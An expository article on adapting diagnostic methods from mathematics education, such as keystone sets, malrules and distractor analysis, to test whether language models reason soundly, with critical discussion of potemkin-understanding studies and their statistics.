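# Using diagnostic tests from mathematics education to detect shallow reasoning in language models

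## What diagnostic tests in mathematics education are for

Diagnostic tests are meant to show how a solver reaches answers, as well as how many are right. Schools use them to guide teaching. *Diagnostic Assessments in Mathematics to Support Instructional Decision Making* (Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff, 2009) places them after screening, which identifies pupils at risk of failing, and before the extra lessons those pupils receive. They are mainly used to separate slips, which are random errors, from misconceptions, which are stable wrong ideas that produce predictable errors. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models now solve ordinary school problems almost without error, but it is hard to tell from their answers how they do it.

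### A pupil with good marks and a wrong rule

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old learning through Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked alone through a fixed sequence of units and needed at least 80 percent to pass each test. Benny was among the few pupils who had completed the most units in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

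In interviews, Erlwanger found that Benny handled decimals by a single rule. He worked with the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in all the numbers of the problem, and gave the answer that many places. This is the usual school method for multiplication, and it gave him the right answer, 0.024, for 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4. But Benny also used it for addition and subtraction, so he got 0.07 instead of 0.7 for 0.3 + 0.4, and 7.41 instead of 0.48 for 7.48 − 7. He was not guessing, since he could explain his methods, applied them consistently, and did not change them under pressure.

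Suppose a test has ten decimal items, eight on multiplication and two on addition. A pupil who follows Benny's rule scores 80 percent and passes, as does a pupil who understands decimals but makes two slips. If a wrong rule gives the right answer on a share *p* of the items, a pupil who always follows it scores *p*, and no one can tell from that score whether the pupil follows the rule or understands the material but is careless.

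Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, gave 127 eighth graders 64 problems on adding and subtracting positive and negative numbers. They looked for "false corrects", right answers that a wrong rule produces, and found that in some cases as many as 27 of the 64 items were false corrects. One pupil always added the sizes of the two numbers and took the sign of the larger. That gives −19 for −14 + −5, which is correct, and −10 for −6 + 4, which should be −2. Birenbaum (1981), in *Error Analysis*, likewise showed that right-or-wrong marking gives much less information than marking that considers the process behind a pupil's answers.

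Splitting the total into a separate score for each skill is of limited help. Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff cite a simulation of a test with a reliability (consistency of scores) of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability of each subscore was 0.53 when there were five subscores and 0.27 when there were fifteen. Even if a low score in "division of fractions" were reliable, the teacher would still have to find out what the pupil had done wrong.

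### Items on which two methods disagree

The remedy is to choose items on which understanding and the suspected surface heuristic lead to different answers. A surface heuristic is a shortcut that relies on wording, numbers or format and works only on familiar items. For example, one decimal addition problem will reveal Benny's rule, but no number of decimal multiplication problems will. The same principle underlies a keystone set, a small set of questions that only someone who understands the concept will answer without error.

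Tatsuoka and colleagues turned the principle into a procedure. Suppose a pupil answers −5 + 6 with +11. The pupil has evidently added 5 and 6, but three rules for choosing the sign would all give a plus here: take the sign of the larger number, take the sign of the second number, or always write a plus. The next item should distinguish between them. On +7 + −9, the first two rules give −16 and the third gives +16. If the pupil answers +16, the tester can predict that the pupil will answer −3 + −4 with +7. A computer version of the test chose each new item to eliminate some of the remaining rules, and it needed at most four items to identify any consistent rule for addition on the researchers' list.

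The guarantee holds only if a pupil applies a rule consistently and that rule is on the list. Quite a few pupils switched rules between items, and the program returned no diagnosis for them. Pupils who had learned with a number line also made different errors from pupils who had learned through verbal stories, so a list of rules compiled from one classroom may fit another badly. There is no reason to expect it to fit a language model better.

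Recent software generates test items on which a faulty procedure and the correct one give different answers. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) encodes 101 documented misconceptions as computer programs, an approach that goes back to BUGGY, a 1978 system for diagnosing pupils' faulty procedures. To detect a pupil who borrows wrongly in subtraction, the generator picks digits that require borrowing. An item like 58 − 23 would not reveal the error, because both procedures give the same answer.

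### What educators mean by understanding

Research on mathematical thinking usually divides knowledge into two types. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of the steps that solve a kind of problem. Conceptual knowledge is harder to define. *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics* (Crooks and Alibali, 2014) compares definitions from 85 sources and identifies six types of definition. Sixty-five percent of the sources defined conceptual knowledge as knowledge of connections, 56 percent as knowledge of general principles, and 28 percent as knowing why a procedure works. Some definitions fit more than one type. Of 41 works on equivalence, the idea that the two sides of an equation represent the same quantity, only 11 explicitly defined conceptual knowledge.

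Diagnostic test items in mathematics education are more precise than the field's definitions of understanding. A typical item is 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but adding everything before the equals sign gives 12, and adding all the numbers gives 15. In some studies, up to 86 percent of American elementary pupils failed such problems, often despite knowing all the arithmetic they needed. Because there is no agreed quantity to measure for "understanding" in general, it is safer to pick a particular wrong method and find an item on which it gives a wrong answer.

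*Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) makes a similar distinction in terms that teachers still use. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why, while instrumental understanding is having "rules without reasons". Skemp described a boy who had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the two given angles and subtracting the sum from 180°. He got ten questions right, then kept using the rule when the exercise moved on to exterior angles and got the next five wrong. Another class gave the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards as 300 square centimetres, explaining that area is always in square centimetres.

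Skemp also conceded that rules are often quicker and more reliable than thinking a problem through, and that even mathematicians who know why a rule works frequently rely on it. Using a shortcut where it works therefore doesn't show what a solver would do where the shortcut fails.

The best-known experiment on surface and structure comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates put together problems about the same objects: all eight paired two problems on rotating discs, and seven paired two on blocks on an inclined plane. The doctoral students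 put together problems governed by the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects were different. For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which objects and laws varied separately, so that sorting by object would produce different piles from sorting by law. The novice whose sorting they printed grouped the problems by object, while a physics professor grouped them by law, with one exception.

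Eight beginners are a small sample, and later work found a weaker contrast. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh (2016) gave a similar task to 403 students in three classes. One class received the seven problems still known from the original study. In that class, 31 percent of students used energy principles as a category, which none of the original eight had done. Nineteen percent used inclined planes, compared with half of the original eight. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) cites a larger study by Veldhuis that supported the original result but also found that advanced beginners sorted by surface and structure at once. Attention to surface features seems to be a matter of degree and may vary from one problem to the next.

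### Language models as test-takers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism for mathematics educators. The program splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A single wrong answer may be just a slip, so a tester has to repeat an item many times before treating an error as a misconception.

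Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Strohmaier and colleagues found that 146 of the 213 studies they reviewed used GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. A benchmark result is a total score, so it doesn't show how a model reached its answers. In 2021 Patel and colleagues deleted the question from the problems in two older benchmarks, and the AI systems of the time still gave the expected answer for 60 to 80 percent of them, because the story and the numbers were enough to guess the usual operation.

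Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, makes matters worse. Developers collect much of that data from the internet. Unlike a school examination, which can be kept secret until students take it, a published benchmark circulates freely there, so a model may answer correctly by recalling the answer.

Many models write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained further to produce long chains of thought on hard problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) notes as a limitation that most existing methods for this training optimize for a correct final answer and give less weight to the steps that lead to it. Erlwanger made much the same complaint about Benny's programme, which rewarded correct answers however the pupil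 had reached them. When Benny scored below 80 percent, he studied the pattern of the correct answers and changed his own to match the answer key. This resemblance is a good reason to check whether models acquire rules like his, though it does not prove that they do.

A tester can read a model's chain of thought as a teacher reads a pupil's written working, and the reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached the correct final answer, its full solution was correct 12.5 percent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was zero. Both models date from around the turn of 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are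 weak evidence about models in use today.

Even a flawless chain of thought leaves some doubt about which method produced the answer. Erlwanger could ask Benny how he decided where to put the decimal point, but a model asked the same question simply generates more text, as Strohmaier and colleagues observe. Children's explanations are also imperfect evidence, since a child may understand an idea without having the words for it. Interviewing a model provides even weaker evidence, so the diagnosis depends more on the choice of test items.

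### Sound reasoning, defined by behaviour

For these tests, reasoning is sound when it uses a method that would still give the correct answer if relevant or irrelevant features of the item changed. Changing the names in a word problem should not affect the answer, but changing "more than" to "less than" should change it to the new correct value. A method is sound over a range of items if *m*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every item *x* in the range, where *m*(*x*) is the method's answer and *c*(*x*) is the correct one. A surface heuristic meets this condition only for the familiar items in the range. Benny's rule is sound over the multiplication of decimals but not over decimal arithmetic as a whole, so calling a method sound means little unless the tester states the range. A finite test can show that a method is unsound, but it can only support the claim that a method is sound.

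The definition does not specify the inner process. A child who pictures the situation satisfies it, and so would a program with thousands of narrow rules that together cover the whole range. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models do not make sense of word problems, because they produce text from learned probabilities and build no model of the situation. Right answers alone cannot confirm or refute this claim, because it concerns what happens inside the system. Knowing that a program draws tokens from probabilities does not settle it either, because the program could compute those probabilities in many ways.

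AI systems proved research-level theorems in 2026, but success on hard problems does not show which method produced a given answer.

The main designs differ in the contrast they create:

| Design | Contrast it creates | Shallow strategy it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor analysis | The right option against wrong options that known misconceptions lead to | Following a misconception, or choosing an option by its look or position |
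| Isomorphic variants | The same mathematical structure under other names, numbers or stories | Recalling a familiar item or its template |
| Problematic problems | The usual operation on the given numbers against what the situation requires | Calculating without regard to the situation |
| Concept inventories | A concept against its documented misconceptions, across many questions | Applying formulas without the concept behind them |
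| Malrules (misconceptions written as exact procedures) | The computed answer of a faulty procedure against the correct answer | Carrying out a wrong procedure consistently |
| Coding of worked solutions | The correctness of the steps against the correctness of the answer | Reaching a right answer by invalid steps |
| Skill diagnosis | Items that require different combinations of skills | Making up for a missing skill with marks earned elsewhere |

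## Whether passing a test shows the same thing in a model as in a person

If a pupil gets five fraction problems right, the teacher usually assumes that the pupil can do the rest of the chapter. This works because pupils misunderstand fractions in a limited number of ways, and an experienced teacher picks problems that expose them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) stated this assumption mathematically and examined whether it holds for language models.

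### Keystone sets

They begin with the set *X* of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string in *X* the value 1 if the string is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation, and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. The set *H* contains the interpretations that people actually hold, which are *c* and every misreading that occurs in practice. One such misreading is that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5. Someone who believes this will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

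A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that can separate the correct interpretation of a concept, *c*, from every other interpretation in *H*, the set of human interpretations. If an interpretation in *H* matches *c* on every string in *S*, it matches *c* on all strings. Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a way humans do will therefore get at least one string in *S* wrong.

Suppose pupils misread "prime number" in only three ways: they count every odd number as prime, they include 1, or they leave out 2 because it is even.

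| Interpretation of "prime number" | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | No |
| Every odd number | Yes | No | Yes |
| The primes and 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The primes without 2 | No | No | No |
| 2 and every odd number above 1 (held by no pupil here) | No | Yes | Yes |

Pupils who count every odd number as prime, and pupils who include 1, get the question about 1 wrong. Those who leave out 2 get that question right but the question about 2 wrong. Neither question is enough alone, so the two together form a keystone set. A language model with the interpretation in the last row would answer both questions correctly but be wrong about 9. When a model agrees with *c* on all of *S* but its interpretation is not *c*, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

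Keystone sets can be so small only because *H* is small. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer yes or no for the numbers from 1 to 100. Two questions fix two of the answers and leave 2⁹⁸ possibilities, only one of which is correct. The test works on the pupils because they hold just four of these interpretations.

Let *L* be the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test of models if *L* = *H*, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. The test would also work if models also misunderstood concepts in ways people don't, provided that the keystone questions caught those misunderstandings. But while teachers have learned what is in *H* from decades of pupils' work, nobody has a comparable list for *L*.

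### Explaining a concept and applying it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2 percent correct.

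Researchers tested whether models that had correctly defined a concept could also use it. In the classification task, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an instance that met extra constraints, such as being about friendship and containing the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The failure rate, which they call the potemkin rate, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

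These figures are on two different scales. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong classifications to make 1 the level of chance:

rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified 27.5 percent of the examples. Generating and editing have no such guessing level, so 0.40 means 40 percent wrong. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and halves all of them to compensate. Halving is a mistake at least for generation. GPT-4o wrote one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts and failed on seven, which gives its reported rate of 0.78.

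It is harder to say how many failures came from a lack of understanding. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none in psychology. Some game-theory prompts required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse). A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong. In psychology, three psychologists set the answer key for classification by majority vote, judging whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, so some "errors" may be differences of opinion.

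Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not fail in the same way, but they base this on selected examples and did not give the tasks to people. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly labelled the words as not rhyming.

### Whether models agree with themselves

A model that fails these tasks may misread the concept consistently, or it may have no fixed reading at all. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept, then asked each model in separate queries whether its own examples were instances. The score is twice the share of contradictions, as before. It was 0.22 overall, so the models contradicted themselves 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored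 0.03 and 0.04.

DeepSeek-R1 nonetheless used the concepts about as badly as the other models, with failure rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52. Perhaps it had stable misreadings, which would help a tester, since diagnostic tests are designed to find stable errors. But a model can also do well on the self-consistency test by writing easy examples, and DeepSeek-R1 could not choose the examples when it classified ones that other people had supplied.

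In another procedure, people don't have to mark the answers to the follow-up questions. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and kept those that a model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. To catch a model that approves everything, the researchers also had it write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that. The grades were unexpected 31 percent of the time, which the researchers doubled to give a rate of 0.62.

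Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. The procedure misses the error when the model approves a wrong answer, so the true rate can only be higher.

The argument gives a lower bound on how often something went wrong in at least one of the two steps, but not on how often the model answers a question wrongly. If a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and, independently, 10 percent of its grades wrong, it rejects its own answer in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of cases, almost twice its rate of wrong answers. The example that the researchers print is a grading error. Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered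 that they are third cousins, then rejected the answer.

Some disagreements may have nothing to do with the concept. The model was instructed to accept an answer only if everything in it was correct, including the reasoning, so a small slip in the explanation was enough for a rejection. A question written by a model may also be ambiguous. And if the model was supposed to introduce an error into an answer but left it correct, the procedure counted a failure even when the grader rightly accepted the answer. The 0.62 measures how often models disagree with themselves and is not a safe lower bound on misunderstanding.

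### Students who can recite a definition

The strongest objection to the experiment with definitions comes from mathematics education, where researchers have long known that students can state definitions they cannot use. Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, distinguished the concept definition, the words that specify a concept, from the concept image, everything a person associates with it, including pictures, examples and procedures. A student may learn to give the correct formal definition while having an unsuitable image, and the image often guides the student's work.

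Tall and Vinner describe a questionnaire in which several students defined real numbers as "complex numbers with imaginary part zero" but did not regard √2 as a complex number. When a model likewise gives a correct definition and then a wrong classification, Mancoridis and colleagues count it as a potemkin.

People also contradict themselves. Of 36 students starting a mathematics degree, 14 said that 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … has the limit 2, but that 0.999… is less than 1. When they later had to write 0.999… as a fraction, 13 of the 14 said that it equals 1. Tall and Vinner explain that different questions call up different parts of a student's concept image, and the student notices a conflict only when the conflicting parts come to mind together.

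Students can keep a misconception about limits even after two years of working with the formal definition. Tall and Vinner asked 22 final-year students whether *f*(*x*) → *b* as *x* → *a* and *g*(*y*) → *c* as *y* → *b* together imply that *g*(*f*(*x*)) → *c* as *x* → *a*. Twenty-one said yes and would not change their minds. The implication is false. If *f*(*x*) = 0 for all *x*, and *g*(*y*) = 0 except that *g*(0) = 1, then both functions tend to 0 at 0, yet *g*(*f*(*x*)) is always 1. The students pictured *f*(*x*) getting close to *b* without reaching it, which the formal definition does not require.

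The closest thing to a human baseline comes from an experiment in Alcock and Simpson's *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, in which 132 first-year students at a high-ranking British university classified 15 sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither. Students who had just written definitions of the terms got 12.4 right on average, misclassifying about 17 percent, and those who had just explained the terms got 13.4, misclassifying about 11 percent. Students who classified first averaged only 10.6. Among those who wrote a definition or explanation, its quality had a correlation of just 0.34 with the classification score.

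These error rates are lower than the models' 27.5 percent, but the comparison is loose. The students had four options instead of two, the researchers chose some sequences because they were unusual, and many of the definitions were incomplete. Still, the results suggest that a good definition does not guarantee correct use in people.

In their earlier *Classification and concept consistency*, Alcock and Simpson found evidence that many students have no fixed basis for classifying sequences. This is a more basic problem for the framework of Mancoridis and colleagues, which assigns each person a single function *f*. If a student's answer depends on what the last question brought to mind, there is no single *f* to test, and the keystone argument is doubtful for people too.

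The LessWrong post also objects that students memorise definitions, though its writer guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. There is a further reason to distrust definitions from models, which have read so many of them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions of technical terms to make them wrong, and every model in the study accepted 69 of the altered definitions. Reasoning models sometimes identified the problem in their chain of thought but accepted the definition anyway, apparently because the term was so familiar.

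Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They concede that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. In a supplementary analysis, they enlarged the keystone set, requiring a model to give a correct definition and also classify several examples correctly. They then tested it on ten more classification questions. Enlarging the set improved the results only modestly.

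This is some evidence that the gap is not due only to an easy first question. But ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time, independently on each question, would meet it only about 35 percent of the time. The researchers also did not show that students who pass the enlarged set go on to get the next ten right. A mathematics teacher would also choose extra questions that expose misreadings, such as whether a constant sequence is increasing, and a few of those might be more useful than many ordinary examples.

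### A version in algebra

Nine of the 32 concepts came from game theory, a branch of mathematics, but none came from algebra or calculus. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in linear algebra. They translated a Chinese university textbook into English, partly to reduce the risk of contamination, and extracted 236 passages that each explain a concept. A language model wrote five to eight multiple-choice questions for each passage, and GPT-4o screened them for clarity and correctness, which left 1,110 concept quizzes.

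Separately, they took textbook exercises that GPT-4o had got wrong through conceptual errors and asked it to describe the concept involved, which it usually did correctly. Their main example is the rational root theorem: if a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, then *p* divides the constant term and *q* divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but when a problem swapped the numerator and denominator, it treated them as if they were in their usual places and gave the wrong answer.

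Gao and colleagues gave the quizzes to three small models. They asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and gave credit only if the model got all four right. Under this rule, accuracy fell from 74 to 46 percent for Qwen2-Math-7B, from 58 to 36 percent for OLMo-2-7B and from 45 to 20 percent for Llama-3-8B. The researchers take these drops as strong evidence that the models rely on shallow heuristics.

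Some of the fall would have happened even if option order had no effect. If Qwen2-Math-7B had an independent 74 percent chance of being right each time, it would get all four versions right only 31 percent of the time. It did better than that, so it was fairly consistent on many questions. Isolating the effect of option order would require asking the same version four times as well. Shuffling options is also a weak test of the concept itself. The rational root problem is a better diagnostic item because using the theorem and following the usual template lead to different answers.

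### Reruns on models of 2026

All the models in these two studies are far behind current ones. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the explain-then-apply test for newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Instead of defining the rule in words, the model wrote a program that carried it out. The model also had to judge whether five other pairs followed the rule, create a new pair, repair a damaged pair, and work backwards from an output grid to an input. Each task began in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its own program.

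The five models produced the correct output grid for 63 to 89 percent of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five of the other tasks for 21 to 58 percent. Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks on the same puzzle. GPT-5.4 passed each task on 74 to 85 percent of puzzles. If its successes had been independent across tasks, it would have passed all five on 34 percent of puzzles, but it did so on 47 percent.

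A closer counterpart to the potemkin rate here is how often a model fails another task after writing a correct program. Calculated from the counts Beger and colleagues report, this rate is 7 percent for judging pairs, 16 percent for creating them and 10 percent for working backwards. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers designed, the rates were 19, 40 and 30 percent. However, a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples, and nearly half of the programs that did so on the new puzzles failed a wider check. In those cases the model had not found the rule, so its failures on the other tasks are unsurprising.

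Beger and colleagues put more weight on cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21 percent of the time. They interpret this as models contradicting rules they have correctly stated. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so we would expect low agreement whatever caused the mistake.

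A smaller experiment suggests that many of the mistakes are slips. It used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. At least one failure appeared in 25.5 percent of trials when the researchers set each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 percent when they set a single task five times. Without the task of creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Repeating one task would therefore have exposed most of the failures. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which probably made slips more common.

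The gap can be much wider when a stated rule conflicts with a familiar one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an invented law of decay. No model passed the whole test in any of the 15 trials, though models passed single parts of it. Typically, a model named the new law correctly but then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics.

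In other areas, the gap depends heavily on the questions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character in a story knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 percent on identifying what characters know and 27.5 percent on using that knowledge. On another, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 points, and one model did slightly better at using the knowledge than at identifying it.

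### What a pass or a failure licenses

The potemkin experiments give good reason not to accept a model's correct definition of a concept as proof that it can use the concept. They are much weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person does, which is the claim that would undermine human tests in general. The experiments measure how often models fail, and models could fail often while making the same mistakes people make.

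A little direct evidence suggests that models' shortcuts differ in kind from people's, at least on some grid puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave for these puzzles. When models gave a rule that worked but was not the intended one, they described it in terms of objects much less than when they gave the intended rule. People showed no such drop.

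Failing a test also does not necessarily show that a model lacks an ability altogether. Under the formal definition, a model lacks the correct interpretation if it is wrong about a single string, a standard few mathematicians would meet for every concept they use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of concluding that models lack an ability because they fail tasks that people pass, since this treats abilities as all or nothing. A model that classifies 93 percent of examples correctly has learned a good deal about the concept, even if it has not learned it as a mathematician has.

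Passing a keystone set designed for people shows that a model does not have the misreadings the set is meant to catch, but the model may have others. To test for those, the tester needs to know which mistakes models make. A natural first step is to check whether models choose the same wrong options as students.

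## What a model's wrong multiple-choice answers reveal

Test writers call the wrong options in a multiple-choice item distractors, and they try to base each one on a mistake that pupils make. The right answer to 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset of pupils' answers, gives 2/5 as an example of a good distractor, because pupils get it by adding the numerators and the denominators separately. A teacher who sees a pupil pick 2/5 therefore has a fair idea of what to reteach. The option 1/5 is harder to interpret, because a pupil who picks it may only have guessed.

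Question writers have traditionally found such mistakes in pupils' written or spoken answers. The learning platform Eedi has released a collection of school mathematics questions that links wrong options to the misconceptions behind them. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), which uses the collection, reports 1,857 questions and 2,587 different misconceptions.

### How to read a distractor

Distractor analysis checks, after a test, whether the wrong options, called distractors, attracted the test-takers who don't know the material. It uses two statistics. Choice frequency is the share of test-takers who pick an option. Option discrimination is the share of the top-scoring 27 percent who pick the option, minus the share of the bottom-scoring 27 percent who do. It should be positive for the right option and negative for a distractor, because people who know the material should avoid wrong answers.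 The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Option for 1/2 + 1/3 | All pupils | Top 27% | Bottom 27% | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 (correct) | 60% | 88% | 30% | +0.58 |
| 2/5 (adds tops and bottoms) | 28% | 6% | 50% | −0.44 |
| 1/6 (multiplies) | 10% | 6% | 16% | −0.10 |
| 1/5 (no clear source) | 2% | 0% | 4% | −0.04 |

Here 2/5 works well and 1/6 works moderately. Hardly anyone picks 1/5, so the teacher learns almost nothing from it. A distractor with positive discrimination would be more worrying, because if the best pupils prefer a "wrong" option, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong.

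Many distractors in real tests don't work well. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 1,542 distractors from tests that nursing teachers in Hong Kong had written. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5 percent of students chose it and its discrimination was negative, meaning that weaker students chose it more often than stronger ones. Only 52 percent of the distractors qualified, and 10 percent attracted no students. Just 14 percent of the four-option items had three functioning distractors.

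The 5 percent rule is hard on easy items. If 96 percent of test-takers answer correctly, only 4 percent remain for all the distractors together, and every one of them fails. In *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations and their recognition*, 68 percent of 2,948 distractors fell below the line, and easier items had more of them. Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, therefore also used a threshold that moves with the item:

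threshold = 0.1 × (1 − share of correct answers)

This means a distractor must attract at least a tenth of the wrong answers, which is 4 percent of test-takers when 60 percent answer correctly and 1 percent when 90 percent do. Pan and Jiang also drew trace lines, which show how the share of test-takers choosing each option changes from the lowest-scoring fifth to the highest. A working distractor's line falls as scores rise.

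Even a popular distractor may be hard to interpret if several mistakes lead to it. For example, three mistaken sign rules give +11 for −5 + 6.

All these figures describe how an item works in a group of test-takers, but a single model is only one test-taker. A model that gets nearly every school item right also gives few wrong answers to study. Researchers get around this by pooling thousands of questions, using weaker models, or examining the probabilities a model assigns to the options it does not choose.

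### Whether models choose the same wrong options as students

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions from three assessment platforms. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5 percent of them were right. Of the questions, 807 were in mathematics and the rest were in biology, physics, social science, reading and the humanities. The models were versions of Qwen and Llama with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

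The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each option in two ways. For option letters, they gave the model the question and all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to A, B, C and D. For option text, they gave the model only the question and calculated the probability it assigned to the wording of each option, averaging over the tokens so that long options were not at a disadvantage.

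For each question, they then correlated the model's probabilities for the three distractors with the shares of students who had chosen them. The correlations they list were 0.28 to 0.37 with letters and 0.13 to 0.18 with text, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Finally, they checked how often a model's wrong answers matched the students' most common error. They matched 49 to 59 percent of the time with letters and 39 to 44 percent with text.

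A model that picked among the three distractors at random would choose the most common one a third of the time. Liu and colleagues do not report this baseline or correct for it, but the shares they found are too high to be explained by chance. The lowest share with letters was 49.2 percent of 1,887 errors, whereas random picking would give 33 percent, plus or minus about 2 points. The lowest share with text, 38.7 percent of 2,079 errors, is closer to a third but still clearly above it.

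Their main summary figure, the alignment score, is harder to interpret. It gives partial credit for errors that some students make:

alignment = (share of students who chose the model's option) ÷ (share who chose the commonest distractor)

In the researchers' example, 30 percent of students choose option B, 20 percent choose C and 15 percent choose D. A model that wrongly picks B scores 1, while picking C scores 0.67 and picking D scores 0.5. Picking a wrong option at random therefore scores (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.72 on average. The models' scores with letters ran from 0.73 to 0.80, so if every question were like this one, some of the models would have scored barely above chance.

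Most of the real questions must have had a more dominant distractor than that, because scores with text went as low as 0.65. The published results allow a rough estimate of the chance score. With text, the smallest Qwen model picked the students' most common wrong answer in 39 percent of its errors, the second most common in 32 percent and the third in 29 percent, and it scored 0.648. With letters, the shares were 52, 33 and 16 percent, and the score was 0.757. If the average score for a second choice is about the same with text as with letters, and likewise for a third choice, these figures imply averages of 0.66 for a second choice and 0.16 for a third. Random picking would then score about 0.61.

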